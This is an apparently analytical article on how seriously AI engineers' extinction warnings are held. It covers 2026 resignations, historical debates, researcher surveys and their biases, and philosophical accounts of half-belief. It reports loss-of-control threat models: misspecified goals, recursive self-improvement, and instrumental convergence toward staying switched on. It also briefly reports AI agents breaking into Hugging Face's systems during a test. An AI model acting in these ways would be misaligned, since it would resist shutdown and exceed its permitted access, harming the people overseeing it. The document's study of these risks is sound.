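# AI pessimism among engineers: how seriously it is held, why it is dismissed, and whether dismissal distorts risk estimates

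## What engineers have warned of, and how they have been received

AI pessimism is the view that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of ending very badly for humanity, usually through extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Many of the people who hold it work on AI themselves. They use the slang term p(doom) for the probability a person puts on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, dates the term to around 2010. People use it for different outcomes, so two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind.

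The engineers discussed here do different jobs. Lab staff work at the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Academic researchers study machine learning at universities, and some move between universities and companies. Software developers mostly use AI tools to write programs or build programs that run on AI models, and they have no special knowledge of what the labs will build next. Most of the warnings that made news in 2026 came from lab staff.

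### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread he posted on X, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and said that executives who sound measured in the press had admitted to fear in private. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that the post had passed 150 million views by September 10.

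Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within minutes. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

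The two posts claim less than many readers took from them. Coxon gave no probability. He wrote "could", which is consistent with believing the chance is one in a hundred. Hubinger gave the 10% estimate, but his ten years run to 2036, well past the end of the decade Coxon wrote about. The press soon mixed up the two claims. The L.A. Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) attributed the 10% to Coxon, and the summary above the newspaper's *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* moved Hubinger's estimate into "this decade".

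Coxon also qualified his headline claim. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, which is in tension with his sentence about "the people building AI" in general. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises an Axios interview in which he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to win would do later.

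### Who took it seriously

Other insiders backed him. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one employee's impression of his colleagues, and people who post in support of a viral warning are a self-selected group, so surveys are a better guide to how common the view is.

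*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Goedecke points out that Christiano had been the main proponent of a slow takeoff, the theory that AI would gain its powers gradually. His warning therefore deserves more attention than most, and is more informative than the same warning from someone who has given it for twenty years. Christiano was joining OpenAI at the time, so he was also explaining a career move.

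Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping invent the methods behind current AI, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In Congress, the concern crossed party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, demanded a ban on superintelligent AI and a global pause, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a firm Trump ally, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session. Senator Ted Cruz found Coxon's words "scary as hell" but still opposed a pause, arguing that China would not join it, according to Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*.

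### Who did not

People rejected the warning in very different ways, including dismissal and discounting. Dismissing a warning means giving it no weight because of who gives it or how it sounds, without considering its content. Discounting it means giving it less weight for a stated reason, such as the speaker's interests.

In the plainest dismissals, people attacked Coxon himself and did not address what he had said about AI. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

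Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, offered both a diagnosis of the people who worry and an argument that the harms can be contained. At a defence industry conference in Washington two days after the resignation, he called such talk a doom loop and put it down to fear of data centres and fear of change, gathered into one nicely written tweet, according to 杨's *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He argued that free markets, cooperation across the industry and contact with government can contain the harms. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's staff because of their interests should also discount Michael, who had led the Defense Department's failed negotiations with the company over military use of its models. The department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over that in court.

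Some scientists also doubted the warnings. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun, a pioneer of the field and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". The psychologist Steven Pinker raised an objection to the warnings instead of dismissing them. In a passage that Alexander quotes and disputes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

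Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But he accepted Coxon as a credible source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since Coxon had worked among them, and he complained that the media rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside his expertise. Many critics of the industry on the left responded by reflex that the companies were just trying to scare people. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shares their distrust and compares the trading of extinction odds to a late-night session in a college dormitory, but criticizes the reflex as too easy.

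### Sixty-six years of the same argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early version of the warning in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959. *Science* published the speech the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), with a line under the title saying that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

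Wiener's argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. A machine that learns can arrive at methods its designers did not foresee, and it can act faster than they can check it. If the goal they gave it differs from what they want, it will pursue the goal they gave it. Wiener imagined a machine that plans wars by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop.

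Arthur Samuel answered him in *Science* that September. Samuel, an IBM computer scientist, knew learning machines firsthand, having written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that the machine derives by following the programmer's rules. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

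Samuel's reply would be decisive against someone who feared that machines will wake up and rebel, but it is much weaker against Wiener, whose war machine follows its instructions exactly. In his phrase about subsidiary intentions, Samuel concedes most of what Wiener needed, because a harmful policy that nobody foresaw can be an intention derived by rule from a badly stated goal. Samuel could still say that the fault lies with the instructions and that people can write better ones, but that answer was stronger in 1960 than it is now. A modern language model acquires the rules by which it works in training, without engineers writing them out. "We know what data we put into them", Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, told the L.A. Times, but he said that people have very little ability to understand or control the systems'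 goals.

In 1960 Samuel took Wiener's argument seriously enough to refute it, but his tone later changed. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed and contrasted it with some of the later ones, including the 1960 article. In a comment on a different paper, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", which describes Wiener without addressing his argument.

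### From the 2023 statement to the calls for a slowdown

For decades after Wiener, the worry stayed mostly at the edges of the field. It moved to the centre in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how so many people with different views could sign it.

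By late 2025, the mood had turned against warnings about AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and officials in Washington took this as evidence that the warnings were wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as saying that the notion of imminent human-level AI had been "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could count against a forecast that human-level AI was a year or two away, but it could not settle whether such AI would be dangerous when it came. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, protested that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

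Events in 2026 undercut even the narrower claim. That summer, during a test, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other companies called for collective action to prepare for superintelligence. Coxon's thread followed, and on September 12 Amodei published a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly endorsed it the same day, as Lincoln Square reported.

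President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported in September 2026.

The warnings continued through the autumn. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In a lecture the same month, Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

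By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading companies had voiced the engineers' worry, and much of the public shared it. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. Dismissal now comes from particular groups, including officials in the Trump administration, parts of the industry and parts of the left. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted much of the online campaign against the people giving the warnings. Johnston is an advocate for those people, and he grants that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

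### Three questions that people run together

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) offers a choice of three explanations for the warnings: the experts are badly wrong, they are exaggerating for relevance or funding, or they are right. These explanations can overlap, because a person can exaggerate for money and still turn out to be right. Sincere people can also be mistaken. Whether the speakers are sincere, whether listeners are right to discount what they say, and whether the claim is true are therefore separate questions.

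Goedecke has followed the AI pessimists for his whole adult life and insists that they are sincere, noting that they spelled out their beliefs for two decades while the subject was still science fiction. Yet he finds their conclusion "too silly to credit" and admits that he is trusting his intuition over a convincing-sounding argument.

Critics who suspect a marketing ploy often conclude that the warning is false, though a bad motive would not make it so. Others just as often infer that a warning is true because the engineers giving it are sincere. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted. The number who warn is some evidence, but its weight depends on whether they reached the view independently and know the relevant facts.

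There can also be reason to discount the same speaker on some grounds and not others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no Anthropic equity to promote, and listeners have little reason to discount his warnings on that ground. His years in pretraining make him a good witness to what his colleagues say and how fast the models improve, but they teach him nothing in particular about pathogens or power grids. Marcus complains that most of the pessimists inside the labs know little about the fields from which they expect catastrophe to come. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by people who have spent their careers arguing against environmental predictions of apocalypse, makes a related demand. It accepts that AI brings real risks but asks for the actual pathway to disaster before crediting anyone's percentage.

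## Surveys: how many AI researchers expect a bad outcome

Surveys reach AI researchers who don't post warnings. One of the best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues collected the newest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, the month of Coxon's thread.

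### The AI Impacts surveys

For the newest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. The addresses belonged to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About one in ten replied. After AI Impacts removed the people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

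In the question that made the news, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. Across all three, 1,489 people answered; 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account, gives the same median and number of answers, and a mean of 18%.

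The table below compares the four rounds. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 risk figure comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
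|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Concern probably rose much less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers. If hardly anyone picks a figure between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share answering at least 10% passes one half. The mean is less prone to such jumps, and it rose only about two points from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the wording they saw. The new share, 51%, is at the top of that range.

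Most of these researchers are optimists in the everyday sense. In 2023, 68% of them thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. These views are consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well while knowing that one in twenty people die of it. So the statement "half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of catastrophe" does not mean that half of them expect a catastrophe, which is false.

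The respondents also disagreed about what to do. AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown only from 5% to 9%. They agreed far more about research, and 72% wanted more or much more work on AI safety. The risk estimates do not translate directly into support for a pause, because someone who puts the risk at 10% may still think that the benefits are worth it or that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers.

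AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds people to survey. Those researchers' views matter most here, and the surveys provide little evidence of whether Coxon described his own colleagues correctly. The newest answers were also 21 months old when published, so they predate the Hugging Face break-in and the other events of 2026.

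Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent and much smaller survey of 103 published AI researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Asked whether an AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the 40% is compatible with the 34% that AI Impacts found two years earlier. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers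 in a survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. That figure combines two policies, and the people who would slow the work may not want to stop it.

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, polled computer scientists on several questions, including the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, and they were divided on it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and showed "significant optimism" about its effect on society. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results from the same period, since the median respondent there gave only a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

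### The people who did not answer

Nine out of ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, so the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% could in principle be almost anything. Of the 1,489 people who answered, about 760 (51%) gave at least 10%. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower number, the share is 760 out of 19,874, or about 4%. If they would all have said 10% or more, it is about 96%. Allowing for mistaken invitations hardly changes this range. AI Impacts removed 23% of the people who replied because they did not belong on the list, and if the same proportion of those who did not reply did not belong either, the range is 5% to 95%.

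Both extremes are very unlikely, and even the lowest figure represents about 760 published researchers. But the range shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that people who ignored the email think roughly like those who answered it. If the true share were 25% instead of 51%, about 23% of non-respondents would hold the view, less than half the rate among respondents.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a gap of that size is implausible. She is defending her own survey, and most of her evidence comes from the 2023 round. Still, her evidence is better than what most pollsters collect. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at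 least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject put people off, more of them should have quit when they reached it.

Concerned people might also have answered because they recognised the organisation. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other things at the same time to get more replies.

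Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had barely considered the matter. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Hardly anyone in that group can have answered the survey out of a passion for AI safety, so enthusiasts did not produce the 2023 median.

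This answers the usual accusation, that worried researchers flooded the survey. It is weaker against the opposite possibility, that researchers who despise the subject stayed away. Grace knows of a few who did. A tiny informal poll suggested to her that something like 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely. If 10% did in 2024, if all of them would have answered below 10%, and if the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%. That small drop would be enough to push the median below 10% again. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk, but not that half of them do.

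Other biases run in the opposite direction. In 2023, researchers who had done their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond gave higher risk figures. Women were only 66% as likely to respond as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That concern applies to the whole field as well as the sample, because people who think working on AI is a bad idea can choose another career.

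### Why other surveys give other numbers

Sceptics often cite a study that seems to contradict all this, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named the threat to human existence. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the British research programme Responsible AI UK called the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk.

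The 3% figure corrects less than that, because it is the share of researchers who worry about extinction most, and the question did not ask how likely they thought it was. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about the misuse of AI, which is already happening. The answers were also spread across many worries, so none had a large share. Malicious use, among the most common, had 11%, misuse 10%, misinformation 9% and jobs 7%. Concluding from the 3% that the other 97% are not concerned about extinction would be the same mistake as concluding from the 7% that 93% are not concerned about jobs.

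The two surveys agree on the order of researchers' worries. AI Impacts gave its respondents a list of things that might happen in the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So researchers rank loss of control well below the misuse of AI by people, even when a survey asks about it directly. Most of the gap between this 46% and the 3% from the open question comes from prompting. A direct question makes respondents consider something they might not have brought up, and allows them to be worried about several things at once.

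Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction, as the 2023 round did, itself promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The objection has some force, since a question that names an outcome suggests that serious people consider it possible. To reduce this effect, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. But a survey has to ask about extinction to measure how probable researchers think it is.

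AI Impacts has also criticised the larger study's methods. The study had a response rate of 4%, outsiders cannot reconstruct how its sample was chosen, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. It also does not seem to report any attempt to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. These are serious weaknesses, and Grace has an obvious interest in pointing them out. But even with a 100% response rate, the 3% would be of little use as evidence about probabilities.

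Who is asked can affect the result more than any change of wording. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled the people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median is two and a half times that of AI researchers in general. One explanation is that these people have studied the problem for longer and know more. Another is that people who consider the risk negligible do not make a career of preventing it. One critic of the poll also complained that the organisers choose guests partly for sharing their outlook and have them read memos by its leading advocates beforehand. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the poll cannot show how much each contributes.

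People without expertise can also give high estimates. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member chose the 40% to 60% range before the event began, well above the safety leaders' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* partly attributes the difference from the AI researchers to self-selection, since people who attend an event on the subject tend to be worried about it already. The organisers also added "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, so these changes may explain some of the gap.

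*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed another group of specialists using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine came from a frontier AI company. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the participants saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers and governments add more safeguards. This figure refers to a different outcome from the 10% given by AI Impacts and by Hubinger, so it can't be added to theirs or used to confirm them. The study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, and humanity has survived many disasters on that scale. But five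 years is also a much shorter period than AI Impacts allows.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The abstract gives the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%, but a table in the paper gives a different figure, so the general pattern is more reliable than that number.

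People may dismiss AI risk because they do not understand it, as advocates of AI safety may conclude, or they may not read about it because they find it far-fetched. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations, although Field also had participants read safety arguments, which is a more direct test. In the much larger AI Impacts sample, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave "similar and somewhat higher" risk figures compared with those who had thought little. The direction is the same as Field's, but the difference is small, so ignorance can explain only a small part of the disagreement among published researchers.

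The public's answers also depend on what the pollster asks. Portfolio cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The question covers everything that AI might change, including medicine, jobs and schools, so a small chance of extinction hardly affects the answer. Citing only Pew to show that experts are not worried, or only AI Impacts to show that they are, leaves out half of the evidence.

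A later poll asked the public about destruction directly. The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12% thought this almost certain. The fieldwork began five days after Coxon resigned and one day after Amodei published his essay, when news coverage of the subject was heavy, so some of the alarm may have faded since. "Moderate risk" could also mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another.

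### What a stated 5% is worth

Numerical answers may not mean much more than verbal ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this on members of the public. According to AI Impacts, the researchers first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. A millionfold drop would turn 5%, or one in 20, into one in 20 million.

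The test gave people a format that made very small numbers easy to write, but at the same time it showed them examples of such numbers, which may have suggested what kind of answer the researchers expected. Asking for a percentage pushes people toward higher answers, because the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is 3,000 times the lightning figure. Neither format is neutral, and the experiment cannot show which set of answers was closer to what people believed, or whether they had any definite belief before they were asked.

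Grace doubts that the effect undermines her results. She argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and is unlikely to write 5%. Many of her respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers cannot all be attempts to express a tiny probability. She also points out that people who have thought hard about the subject do not give lower figures, which they would if reflection corrected the error. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.

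These are good arguments against the idea that AI researchers made a mistake with decimals, but weaker ones against the suspicion that "5%" is a figure of speech for "unlikely, but I would not rule it out". Someone who uses the number like that would choose 5% over 1% because 1% sounds dismissive, without having compared it with anything. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its test on the public, and nobody has yet run it on AI researchers. The effect on them might be much smaller, because they are more used to probabilities.

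The AI Impacts data suggest that researchers' estimates are also imprecise. One version of the extinction question asked about the risk from future AI in general, and another asked only about the risk from humans being unable to control it. The second risk is part of the first, so it cannot be larger. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the likely cause is that the mention of lost control brought a vivid story to mind.

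Forecasts of timing vary even more. In the 2024 round, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098, which is 56 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. The survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar gap, with forecasts of 45 years for the tasks and 122 for full automation of labour.

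For these reasons, it would be a mistake to multiply the 10% by the world's population and present the result as expected deaths, or to treat the move from 5% to 10% as a measured increase in danger. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and says they are better treated as a reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis than as figures to act on. Her stronger claim is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the surveys prove them wrong. That claim holds even if respondents who answer 10% don't mean exactly 10%, as long as they don't mean zero.

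## Interviews and fieldwork: how seriously the belief is held

A researcher can type 10% into a survey in seconds and may not think about it again for a year. Interviews and fieldwork let people explain their views, and the interviewer can notice what a questionnaire would miss, such as hesitation, a joke, or a career plan that makes sense only if the person expects AI to change everything. But interviewers reach few people and usually choose whom they talk to.

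Philosophers have described several states between believing what one says and not believing it, and each description predicts different behaviour. Critics of the engineers tend to consider only the two extremes.

### Between belief and disbelief

The British philosopher H. H. Price described one such state in his 1964 paper *Half-Belief*, now available from the Gifford Lectures. A half-believer thinks, feels and acts like a believer in some settings, and in others like someone who rejects the idea or has never heard of it. Price's main example is a man who is religious on Sundays. In church he inwardly agrees with what he sings and feels real reverence. During the week he rarely prays and hardly ever forgives anyone.

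A half-belief is different from a belief held with low confidence. Someone who thinks a letter will probably come tomorrow holds that view all day unless they learn something relevant, such as that the letter writer is ill. A half-belief comes and goes with the setting while the evidence stays the same. For example, a man who normally avoids walking under ladders will walk under one without a qualm if he is about to miss a train. So an engineer who gives a 5% chance of extinction at work, at home and on television, and plans accordingly, is reporting a modest probability rather than a half-belief.

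The Sunday believer isn't lying either, because he means what he says when he says it, while a liar doubts or disbelieves his own claim. A person who is joking, by contrast, doesn't present the claim as true, so the same joke can come from a full believer, a half-believer or someone who finds the idea absurd.

Price also points out that people can half-believe things for which there is strong evidence. Many people act as if they only half-believe that exercise is good for them. If engineers turned out to half-believe in an AI catastrophe, we would learn very little about AI from that. Their half-belief may also be temporary, since many people pass through half-belief on the way from one outlook to another.

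Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *In Between* (2001) that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. He thinks of belief as a bundle of tendencies to act, feel and reason in certain ways, and a person can have many of these tendencies without having all of them. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) discusses a woman, Juliet, who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent but often reacts as if they were not. Another of his characters has a new route to work and keeps forgetting it when he plans his day. Both are sincere, but they don't yet consistently act in line with their judgments.

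Other philosophers interpret the same behaviour differently. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* mentions one who thinks Juliet flips back and forth, another who thinks she believes in equality throughout but has contrary habits, and a third who thinks she doesn't believe in it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's general account of belief. We can study engineers without settling this dispute, but it is a reason to describe what they say and do in each setting before asking whether they "really" believe what they say.

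In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual belief from what he calls religious credence. He argues that factual beliefs guide people in every setting, inform their other reasoning and change in response to contrary evidence, whether people like it or not. Religious credence, in his account, guides people mainly on particular occasions, resists evidence and helps mark who belongs to the group. By Van Leeuwen's test, Christiano's warning looks like factual belief, because Christiano had long expected AI to gain its powers gradually and changed his mind about how soon the danger could come.

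| State | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | The same modest estimate everywhere, which moves only with the evidence |
| Lying | A claim made to the audience that matters, and a different view in private |
| Joking | No literal claim; the speaker's earnest answer could be anything |
| Half-belief (Price) | Real fear or effort in some settings and none in others, on the same evidence |
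| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Sincere agreement, with habits and reactions that don't fit it |
| Credence (Van Leeuwen) | Conviction on the group's occasions, little response to evidence, a badge of membership |

An observer has to see the same person in at least two settings to tell most of these apart. An interview about AI risk shows only one, and it is the one in which a half-believer would be most convinced, as church is for Price's Sunday believer.

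### Gates's interviews with researchers

Vael Gates ran the largest set of interviews, in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 of the 97 interviewees were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and that the other five came from outside recommendations. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which describes the first 11 transcripts released, Gates emailed people without an introduction, paid them, and talked to them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

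Gates asked interviewees to react to the main argument for concern, which is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. As an example, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and explained that engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both within the hour.

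Those 18 changed their answers while hearing arguments and responding to follow-up questions. It is reasonable to change one's mind in response to an argument, so they aren't necessarily half-believers in Price's sense. Their changes do show how much a yes-or-no answer can depend on when in the conversation someone asks the question.

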